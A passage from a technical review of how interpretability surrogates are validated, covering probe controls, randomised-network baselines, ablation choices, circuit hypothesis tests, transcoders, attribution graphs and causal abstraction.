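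For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the system uses the information. For example, a probe is enough to check whether a hospital's patient records still reveal a patient's sex after being converted into activations. But someone who proposes a surrogate is also claiming that the variable helps produce the behaviour, and probe accuracy cannot establish that.

### Controlling for the probe

A more basic worry is that the probe, rather than the system, may have done the work. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a check on this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They assign each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and train a second probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe has to memorise them. The selectivity of a probe is

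selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the network. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. On the harder task of predicting which words depend on which, neural probes were more accurate and could be made more selective with a small loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining such probes, often did not make them more selective.

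Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where this assumption seems to fail. Its method, which uses prompts to extract properties from a language model, scored about 94 per cent on parts of speech but also 74.48 per cent on the control task. This gave it the lowest selectivity score of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments indicated that it was the most selective. A random label is still a fixed function of the word, so any representation that identifies the word helps the probe learn the label.

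Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative that measures effort as well as accuracy. The score is the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, which includes a description of the probe and corrections of its mistakes. If probes on two representations both reach 97 per cent accuracy, but one needs 1,000 bits and the other 50,000, the property is much easier to extract from the first representation. Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's experiments, including a neural probe known for its low selectivity, and argue that description length gives sensible results without the tuning that control tasks require.

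Researchers now design controls for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The experimenters therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with average AUROC margins of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

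The baseline can change how impressive a result looks. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a probe predicts whether a model will follow its system instructions or a conflicting request from the user. The data are balanced, so guessing would score 0.5, and the best probe scored 0.97. But a classifier given only surface features of the prompts scored about 0.80, so the probe's contribution is about 0.17.

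### Comparison with randomised networks

Even a well-controlled probe can succeed because of the network's architecture rather than anything the network has learned. The sentiment probe on a randomly initialised BERT is an example. A random network still gives each word its own arbitrary vector, and averaging the activations over a sentence keeps a rough record of the words in it. From the 300 labelled sentences, a probe can begin to learn which vectors go with positive reviews, so the information about sentiment comes from the labels rather than the network.

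*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a hypothesis test to separate the contribution of training. The investigator makes B copies of the network with random weights, runs the same probe on each, and counts the number k that do at least as well as the trained network. The p-value, the probability of so good a result if training had contributed nothing, is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the test is practical even for fairly large models.

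The paper's Appendix A applies the test with 100 randomised networks to sentiment and parts of speech in BERT. Some apparent discoveries disappeared, and the surviving effects were much smaller than a comparison with chance would suggest. The appendix also repeats an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had found that linear probes could recover the latitude and longitude of places from language models. Some readers took that finding as a sign of an internal map. The repeat compares Pythia-160m, a small open model, with 20 copies that keep the trained word embeddings but randomise all the later layers. The embeddings alone beat random guessing by about 100 standard deviations. By the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations ahead of the randomised copies, though the paper describes the improvement as slight. Much of the geographic information was therefore already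 in the embeddings, and the later layers added a small but statistically clear amount.

Which part of the network to randomise depends on the claim under test. Randomising everything would have credited the later layers with information that the embeddings contain. Randomly rotating a layer's activations would be a sensible test of a claim about individual neurons, but not of a linear probe's result, because the probe can recover the same information after the rotation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls eliminating such artefacts a very low bar, and a trained network can pass these tests with information that it never uses.

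### Removing the information

The most direct way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to delete that information and see whether behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, projected the probe's direction out of the activations, and repeated this with new probes until linear probes could no longer find the property. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words. Across properties, the accuracy of an ordinary probe did not correlate with the damage caused by removal, so ranking properties by probe accuracy would reveal little about which ones BERT relies on.

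The repetition matters because a property may be readable in many directions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, three standard methods each found a direction that cleanly separated the two outcomes, but the directions were almost perpendicular. The mean cosine similarities for the three pairs were 0.022, 0.069 and 0.296, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Deleting one of these directions could leave the others largely intact, so the model might still use the property even if the deletion doesn't change its behaviour.

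*Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026) uses very well controlled probes. On a task that involves combining permutations of three objects, a probe on a transformer reached 93.83 per cent accuracy, while control probes averaged less than 18 per cent. These results show that the information can be read from the model's internal states. To test whether the model needs that information, a researcher still has to remove all of it, which ablating a single direction may not do.

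Removal can also delete more than the intended property. If singular subjects tend to occur in short sentences, deleting grammatical number may also delete some information about length, and the model's performance may drop because of that loss instead. Removing an equal number of random directions shows how much deletion in general harms performance, but it does not separate the effects of two properties that are entangled in the activations.

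### Causal states

Probes test for variables that the investigator has already chosen. Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and Karl Young began in 1989, specifies which variables a valid surrogate should have. It treats the system as a process that produces a sequence of symbols, and it groups together all the histories that have the same consequences. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probability to every possible future:

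P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2).

The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's ε-machine. Under Méloux and colleagues' criterion, a surrogate is valid if its states correspond one to one with those of the ε-machine. More detail about the past would then not improve its predictions. The construction resembles an information bottleneck with the past as input and the future as target that must keep all predictive information.

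In one example process, a 0 is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is followed by 0 or 1 with equal probability. A typical stretch is 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 1. Only the last symbol affects the probabilities of what comes next, so the process has two causal states, A (the last symbol was 1) and B (the last symbol was 0).

The process enters B only from A, and does so half the time, so P(B) = P(A)/2. Since the probabilities add up to 1, P(A) = 2/3 and P(B) = 1/3. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states, which is the average amount of memory that optimal prediction requires:

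C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

Two rival surrogates show why the two-state machine is the right size.

| What the surrogate remembers | States | Memory (bits) | Uncertainty about the next symbol (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.918 |
| The last symbol | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 |
| The last two symbols | 3 | 1.585 | 0.667 |

Forgetting the last symbol makes predictions worse, and remembering the last two uses more memory without improving them. Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in 2001 that the causal states are the unique smallest set of states that predicts optimally. Few other accounts of validity have such a guarantee.

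The guarantee concerns the process, though, and several mechanisms may produce the same process. The word "causal" is also misleading here, because the definition uses only conditional probabilities, not interventions. A machine might flip a fair coin, hold the result in a hidden buffer for one step, and then display it. The displayed symbols are random, so their ε-machine has a single state and zero complexity. This surrogate predicts the display from its own past as well as any model can, but it leaves out the buffer, which determines the next symbol exactly.

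### Closure and consistency

*Software in the Natural World* (Rosas et al., 2024) studies when a high-level description of a system is self-contained, in the way that a programmer can predict and control a program without tracking the computer's voltages. A description is informationally closed if the system's full internal history predicts the description's future no better than the description's own history does. A description of only the displayed coin flips is not informationally closed, because reading the buffer improves the prediction by one bit. A description is causally closed if intervening on the system's details gives no more control over the description's future than intervening on the description's own states.

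Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues (2024) developed related conditions for neuroscience, where the aim is to group patterns of neural activity into cognitive states. Behavioural causal consistency requires that any two internal states with the same label have the same effect on behaviour when an experimenter imposes them:

P(behaviour | do(state 1)) = P(behaviour | do(state 2)).

Dynamic causal consistency also requires that two states with the same label now share a label at the next step. Méloux and colleagues point out that statistical physicists have a similar requirement, macroscopic invariance, which they test by changing one variable at a time rather than setting a complete state.

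A counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3 and beeps only at 0 illustrates the difference. Labelling its states "zero" and "not zero" satisfies the behavioural condition, because 1, 2 and 3 are all silent, but violates the dynamic condition, because 1 moves to another silent state while 3 moves to the beep. Labelling them "even" and "odd" satisfies the dynamic condition, because the labels always alternate, but violates the behavioural condition, because 0 beeps and 2 does not. Only a surrogate that distinguishes all four counts meets both conditions.

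In the same example, a description that records only "zero" and "not zero" is informationally closed but not dynamically consistent. It is closed because an observer can predict every beep after the first by counting the steps since the last one. Rosas and colleagues allow a surrogate to use its memory of earlier states, whereas dynamic consistency requires the present label alone to be enough. A researcher who wants each label to stand for a complete cognitive state has reason to prefer dynamic consistency, the stricter condition.

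These conditions are hard to check in living brains because experimenters can rarely impose a full pattern of activity. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues demonstrated their method on recordings of neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, but inferring the effects of interventions from recordings requires additional causal assumptions.

### Belief states in transformers

Optimal prediction is harder when an observer cannot tell which state the source is in. Suppose a source has two hidden modes and stays in its current mode with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in the first mode and 0.2 in the second. An observer who starts at 50–50 and sees a 1 should assign probability 0.8 to the first mode, or 0.74 for the next step, since the source may switch. A second 1 raises this to about 0.92, or 0.84 after allowing for a switch. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.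 They generally keep taking new values, so a source with only two hidden modes can have infinitely many causal states. The smallest surrogate that predicts optimally may therefore be too large for anyone to understand.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in transformers, the architecture used in language models. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from sources with a few hidden states. For a source with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the set of all possible beliefs forms a fractal. A linear map from the network's activations to the triangle reproduced this fractal. For another source, different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network still represented these beliefs differently,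 although the experimenters had to combine activations from several layers to see this.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary probing result, because the theory predicted the whole pattern before anyone examined the network. But the method is still a linear probe, and it could find part of the pattern even in a randomised network. A belief depends mainly on the most recent symbols, which an untrained transformer also carries forward. Shai and colleagues found that the fractal emerged during training, which counts against that explanation. Finding the pattern does not by itself show that later layers use it to make predictions.

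Later work reports that a network's internal states can differ from the beliefs of an optimal predictor. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) report that networks can learn representations, borrowed from the mathematics of quantum theory, that need fewer dimensions than ordinary beliefs about hidden states. Which surrogate is smallest therefore depends on the kinds of state the investigator allows. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) examined how attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from earlier positions, updates beliefs. An ideal observer revises its belief one symbol at a time, but a single attention layer has to process all the earlier symbols in parallel. The researchers predicted from this constraint that the first layer's activations would form a distorted version of the ideal pattern. They found the distortion and showed that later layers refine the pattern.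 A surrogate that updates exactly would therefore misdescribe the first layer, even though it would correctly describe the source of the training data.

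## Circuits and replacement models

A probe can find information that a network never uses. To avoid this problem, researchers who look for circuits check whether a subgraph of the network still reproduces the behaviour when they ablate, or switch off, everything else. This directly tests the assumption that the omitted parts don't matter. The abstraction map is trivial here, because every component of the surrogate is a component of the system and keeps its original weights. When a network's own components are too hard to interpret, some researchers replace them with more interpretable ones.

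### Running part of a network

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, describe a language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. An edge connects one node's output to another's input, and a circuit keeps only some of the edges between the model's input and its output. In one of their examples, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and the model should continue with a number above 73. Testing a proposed circuit for this task takes four steps:

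1. Choose a set of such prompts and a score, such as the probability the model gives to years after the starting year minus the probability it gives to the others.
2. Run the whole model and record the score.
3. Run it again, but feed a replacement value along every edge outside the circuit.
4. Compare the two scores.

Step 3 needs a replacement value because the nodes inside the circuit still take a number as input along each missing edge. Zero ablation supplies 0. Mean ablation supplies the component's average activation over some reference set of inputs. Resampling supplies the activation from a run on a different input, often a corrupted copy of the original. For instance, changing 1973 to 1901 keeps the form of the sentence but removes nearly all the constraint on the answer.

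Circuit faithfulness is the closeness of the two results, averaged over the prompts, and it depends on which part of the output is scored. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues found that in a variety of language models, a small subgraph of mostly early-layer nodes can reconstruct the head of the output distribution (the most probable next tokens). An investigator who scores only those tokens will probably accept a smaller circuit than an investigator who compares whole distributions.

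### How the choice of ablation changes the verdict

Consider a toy classifier of film reviews. Let s be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, with equal probability. The classifier has three components:

a = s, b = 2s, c = 4.

The classifier answers "positive" if a + b + c is greater than 4. The sum is 7 for positive reviews and 1 for negative ones, so the classifier is always right. The table gives the accuracy of three candidate circuits when everything outside them is ablated.

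| Circuit | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| b | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| a and c | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Circuit a fails under zero ablation because the method removes c, a constant that carries no information about the review but that the threshold depends on. Few people would count this as a serious fault in the explanation. The circuit also fails under resampling, for a better reason. Resampling gives b the value from a randomly chosen review, and because b has the larger weight, it overrides a whenever the two disagree. Mean ablation hides b's influence by setting b to 0, a value it never takes in the intact classifier.

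Resampling can also fail, because the replacement values may carry the information that the investigator meant to remove. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, on a task where a model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. They built the prompts in pairs that differ in the variable's type but share its name. When they took replacement values from the other prompt in the pair, those values still carried the name, so a circuit could score well without the part of the network that copies it. They found that good scores were much easier to get this way, but that the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

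### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be faithful and still omit half of the mechanism. Kevin Wang and colleagues therefore used three criteria in 2023 when they studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". Write F for the average score, M for the whole model and C for the circuit. The criteria are:

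- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: for every set K of components in the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K of the others such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score substantially.

Under mean ablation, circuit a in the toy classifier is faithful but incomplete. Removing a from the circuit leaves nothing that varies and reduces accuracy to 50 per cent, whereas the whole model still has b without a and stays at 100 per cent. The circuit of a and b is complete. It is also minimal because removing a matters once b is gone, even though removing either component alone changes nothing. Adding c would make the circuit non-minimal.

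Checking completeness exactly is expensive. A circuit with 20 components has more than a million subsets, so investigators have to sample or search. A cheaper approach is to intervene in both directions. Noising puts a corrupted value into a normal run, and denoising puts a normal value into a corrupted run. Suppose a component receives two inputs, both 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted one:

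| How the inputs combine | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both) | Output lost | No change |
| OR (needs either) | No change | Output restored |
| ADDER (sums them) | Output halved | Output half restored |

Adding noise alone will miss both inputs to an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines noising with denoising to recover more complete circuits and to distinguish the AND, OR and ADDER gates within them.

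### Hypothesis tests for circuits

None of these criteria includes a threshold for closeness. Shi and colleagues turned them into statistical tests, each with a null hypothesis that would be true of a perfect circuit.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the whole model on random inputs from the task. If they are equally good, each should score higher on about half the inputs, so the null hypothesis is that the circuit's chance of scoring higher is between 0.4 and 0.6.

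In the independence test, the investigator knocks out the circuit and scores what remains of the model. If the circuit was solely responsible for the model's performance on the task, the remainder's score on an input should be statistically independent of the whole model's score on that input. Shi and colleagues measure the dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion.

The minimality test compares the effect of removing one edge of the circuit with the effect of removing an irrelevant edge. Nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant, so the experimenters add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change in score. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times. The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit's own edge has a larger effect than over 90 per cent of these random removals. If the experimenters reject this hypothesis for any edge,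 after correcting for testing many edges, the circuit contains an unnecessary edge.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a transformer, so the correct circuit was known. One program reverses a sequence and the other computes how often a symbol occurs. Researchers had found the other four in models trained the usual way, where each circuit handles one task: induction (continuing a repeated sequence), indirect object identification, greater-than comparison, and docstring completion (predicting the next variable name in a Python function's documentation).

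| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test can mislead in both directions because it counts only how often each model scores higher, not by how much. A circuit that is always slightly worse fails, while one that is much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not reject the null hypothesis, which is more likely with few inputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these two tests miss a bad circuit.

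The failures on minimality are easier to interpret. The experimenters could delete about half the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers, so the results were worse for the more realistic model.

More lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's size. On these two tasks, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone cannot establish the quality of a circuit.

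*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls these tests the closest existing version of the practice it recommends, although its preferred comparison is with networks whose weights are random. A separate problem is that the circuit found for a behaviour also depends on the prompts and the search method, so one behaviour can have rival circuits.

### Replacement models

An attention head or an MLP layer usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so a circuit made of such components may be faithful and still hard to read. A transcoder is a wide, more legible network that replaces an MLP layer. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input using many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often describe a feature in words, such as "the word 'digital'" or "a sum ending in 5". *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied transcoders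 to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to re-examine the greater-than circuit.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this work at Anthropic. Each of their features reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. Their replacement model uses these features in place of every MLP layer and keeps the original attention layers. They built such models for an 18-layer transformer and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest version for the 18-layer transformer, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on about 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easy cases.

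Half is too low for a surrogate meant to explain individual answers, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the activations at their values in the original run, and add an error term at each layer. If a layer's true output in some direction is 5 and the features supply 4.2, the error term supplies 0.8. The local model then matches the original's output on that prompt exactly, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

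The explanation is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edge weights. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths, each running from a word through features for its initial letter to the output.

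Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on the error terms. The completeness score (unrelated to the completeness of circuits) is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced back to the input tokens. Suppose a graph is a chain of three links from token to output, and each node receives 80 per cent of its input from the previous node and 20 per cent from an error term. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

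For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately on each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. Part of the difference may come from path length, since features that write to many layers shorten the paths and each extra step adds error.

Even these graphs are too big to read, so the researchers prune them. For another acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, compared with 236 nodes and 0.87 under the lightest pruning shown. The diagrams in the paper are even smaller, and the researchers deliberately did not measure whether these diagrams are sufficient.

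### Checking the graph by perturbation

The local model matches the original by construction, so the evidence has to come from interventions. Experimenters hold the original model's attention patterns fixed, suppress or reverse a group of its features, and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the others mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This is consistent with the model adding 9 to 9 for the last digit and keeping the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The separation into pathways is well supported, but the details of the arithmetic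 are less so.

Across many pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the later feature of ablating the earlier one. A stricter test is to apply the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, then compare the changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger sets of features reconstructed the layers better but did no better on this test, and in some respects did worse. Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as sources of hypotheses that need testing one by one, which seems right.

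The graphs also leave out some of the computation by design. Because attention is frozen, they show what information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved. In the acronym example, the word "National" appears to have almost no influence, and the researchers suspect it acts mainly through attention.

### Transcoders that use a different mechanism

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs on the training data and compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple case. The system takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It computes each one with two units,

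|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers these units almost exactly.

Olah then repeated one input in the training data, the list p, which has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature that responds specifically to p and outputs p. The system has no such feature, since it treats p like any other list. Training penalises the number of active features, which favours memorising p because that takes one feature instead of the three that the faithful solution needs.

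For example, the strength of the memorised feature could be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which equals 1 at p and gives the correct output. If x₁ drops to 0.5, the system returns 0.5, 1, 1 in the first three places, but the memorised feature, acting alone, returns 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. The results differ because each of these outputs depends on all three inputs in the transcoder but on only one in the system.

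One possible remedy uses a layer's Jacobian, the table of slopes that records how much each output changes with each input. When Olah penalised differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the system's, the memorised feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were slightly distorted. A transcoder may also be able to lower this penalty without matching the system's mechanism, by using features that have steep slopes but are barely active. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real networks, where many features share the same neurons and blur the slopes.

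The note is informal, and Olah asks readers to give it no more weight than preliminary results at a lab meeting. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in language models. The problem may be limited because a transcoder has to match the network after every layer, which leaves less room for a different algorithm than matching only the final answer would.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

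To make circuits readable, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they used an algorithm to search for the smallest set of nodes that kept the error below a fixed level when all other nodes were mean-ablated. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall performance. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Two neurons detect the opening quote and classify it as single or double, and an attention head carries the result to the end of the string.

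The researchers checked the circuits in several ways. The model still performed well on the tasks when they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, and performed much worse when they ablated only the circuit. The second check matters because mean ablation can be too lenient a test. In the toy classifier, circuit a would fail the second check, since accuracy stays at 100 per cent without it.

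Their most persuasive check concerns a circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. According to their analysis, the model detects opening brackets, averages the detections over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 100 give only 0.02, so a long nested list should make the model close only one bracket. It did, and unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list made the model close two. These predicted errors occurred in the full model, on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. However, the researchers interpreted only three tasks by hand, including this one, and chose them because they seemed simple.

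Gao and colleagues also say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test from 2022. This test requires that the model's behavior not change when values that the explanation treats as equivalent are swapped, or when an irrelevant node is set to any value it takes on ordinary data. Their circuits meet the first requirement only on some tasks, and they found the second much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They argue that an unnatural average value should damage performance far more often than it helps, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. The toy classifier is an exception, but their second check would catch it.

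The larger limitation is scale. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. However, they also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with linear maps to translate between their activations. When they changed the quote-type signal in a sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose sharply. A second such experiment had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of the dense models it examined.

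### Self-repair

Ablation tests are harder to interpret when removing a component changes how the rest of the network behaves, as it often does. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the main ones are ablated, and Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this kind of compensation the hydra effect. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the score of the correct answer while its backup adds nothing. If ablating the head causes the backup to add 2.5, the score falls by only 0.5. The head then appears nearly irrelevant, even though it contributed the full 3 in the normal run.

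The objection mainly affects tests of necessity. A circuit run on its own can still reproduce the behaviour, because the experimenter has also ablated any backup outside it. But if the experimenter ablates the circuit and the behaviour persists, the circuit may be wrong, or it may be right and have a backup.

One reply is to freeze the backup at its normal value while ablating the head. The score then falls by 3, the head's direct contribution. Ameisen and colleagues do something similar when they hold attention patterns fixed, which prevents any repair that works through attention. But the experiment then no longer shows how the network would respond to the ablation if nothing were frozen, which someone needs to know to remove a behaviour from a model.

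Another reply is to include the backup components in the circuit. The completeness criterion requires this, since it compares the circuit with the whole model after the same components have been removed from both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats self-repair as a case of overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the behaviour, and recommends more targeted interventions to tell them apart. Ameisen and colleagues question whether a mechanism has to be necessary at all, since several mechanisms often contribute to an answer in parallel, and each may be worth identifying even if the model could answer without it.

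A circuit can leave out some redundant components. In the bracket circuit, a later attention layer amplifies a signal that an earlier one has already written. When Gao and colleagues replaced the later layer's contribution with a linear function of the earlier one, the model's average loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the later contribution to zero. They therefore removed the later layer from the circuit and scaled up the earlier signal to compensate. They warn that such rescaling is powerful and, if used freely, can hide real differences between components that only look redundant.

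## Agreement under matched interventions

A circuit consists of the network's own components, so researchers can test it by ablating everything else. Many surrogates have variables that match no single component. For example, an investigator might suspect that a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them, but that intermediate sum may not be stored in any single neuron. Researchers can test such claims with causal abstraction, under which a surrogate is valid if setting one of its variables has the same effect as setting the matching part of the system, after translating the system's response into the surrogate's terms.

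### Exact transformations and constructive abstractions

Paul Rubenstein and colleagues asked in 2017 when two causal models with different levels of detail are consistent descriptions of the same situation. Their answer, the exact transformation, uses two translations. One, written τ, turns states of the system into states of the surrogate. The other, written ω, turns interventions on the system into interventions on the surrogate. For every intervention i in a chosen set, the following must hold:

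τ(state of the system after i) = state of the surrogate after ω(i).

The translation ω must also preserve order. If one intervention on the system sets everything that another sets and more, its translation must set everything that the other's translation sets, though the two translations may be identical.

Total cholesterol shows how a surrogate can fail. Suppose a patient's risk score is LDL cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol, and a surrogate replaces the two with their total. Setting the total to 180 could mean setting LDL to 130 and HDL to 50, which gives a risk score of 80, or setting LDL to 110 and HDL to 70, which gives a score of 40. The surrogate predicts only one score for a total of 180, so it is wrong about at least one of these interventions.

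Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern tightened the definition in 2019 by restricting how the two translations may relate to each other. In constructive abstraction, their last and simplest version, each surrogate variable stands for its own cluster of system variables, and the translation of states determines the translation of interventions. Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) proved in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* that a surrogate is a constructive abstraction exactly when it can be built from the system by dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. In the thirteen-variable network from the opening section, dropping the second hidden layer leaves nine variables, merging each pair of units in the first leaves the logic circuit's seven, and merging values reduces each pair to a 0 or a 1.

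Disjoint clusters suit a network built by hand, but trained networks often spread one concept over many neurons that also carry other concepts. Setting those neurons to fixed values would also overwrite the other concepts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore allow interventions that change what a mechanism computes without replacing it entirely. In one of their examples, the intervention fixes a single digit of a number. If a variable would have been 352, fixing its tens digit to 9 makes it 392, and the other two digits still depend on the variable's causes.

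Such operations qualify only if they behave like ordinary interventions. Operations on different targets must give the same result in either order, and a later operation on the same target must override the earlier one. Fixing digits meets both conditions, but flipping a bit fails the second because flipping it again restores the original value instead of overriding the first flip.

### The abstraction map and the consistency equation

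Méloux and colleagues use the constructive version and put two conditions on the abstraction map:

1. Each part of the system belongs to exactly one surrogate variable or to none, and each surrogate variable has at least one part.
2. Each surrogate variable has a value map, which converts the states of its parts into its own values, and every one of those values is reachable from some state of the parts.

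If two surrogate variables shared a neuron, an experimenter could not always set one without disturbing the other. If no state of the system corresponded to some surrogate value, nobody could test what the surrogate predicts for that value.

The surrogate E is then valid if it satisfies the consistency equation

E(all variables | τ_u(u), do(ν)) = τ(M(all variables | u, do(μ))).

Here u is a draw of the system's outside inputs and noise, τ_u translates that draw for the surrogate, ν is an intervention on the surrogate, and μ is any matching intervention on the system M. The equation must hold for every u and every matching pair of interventions. If the surrogate is deterministic, it has no noise and τ_u drops out. If the system is random and investigators don't know how its noise corresponds to the surrogate's, they compare the distributions of results instead. This is a weaker test, on the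 interventional rung of Pearl's ladder rather than the counterfactual one.

One surrogate intervention usually has several matches in the system. In the thirteen-variable network with inputs of 0 and 1, B1 = 0 means the first two inputs differ, so the matching pair of units can be (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both settings must have the same effect, and they do, because the next layer uses only the sum of the two units.

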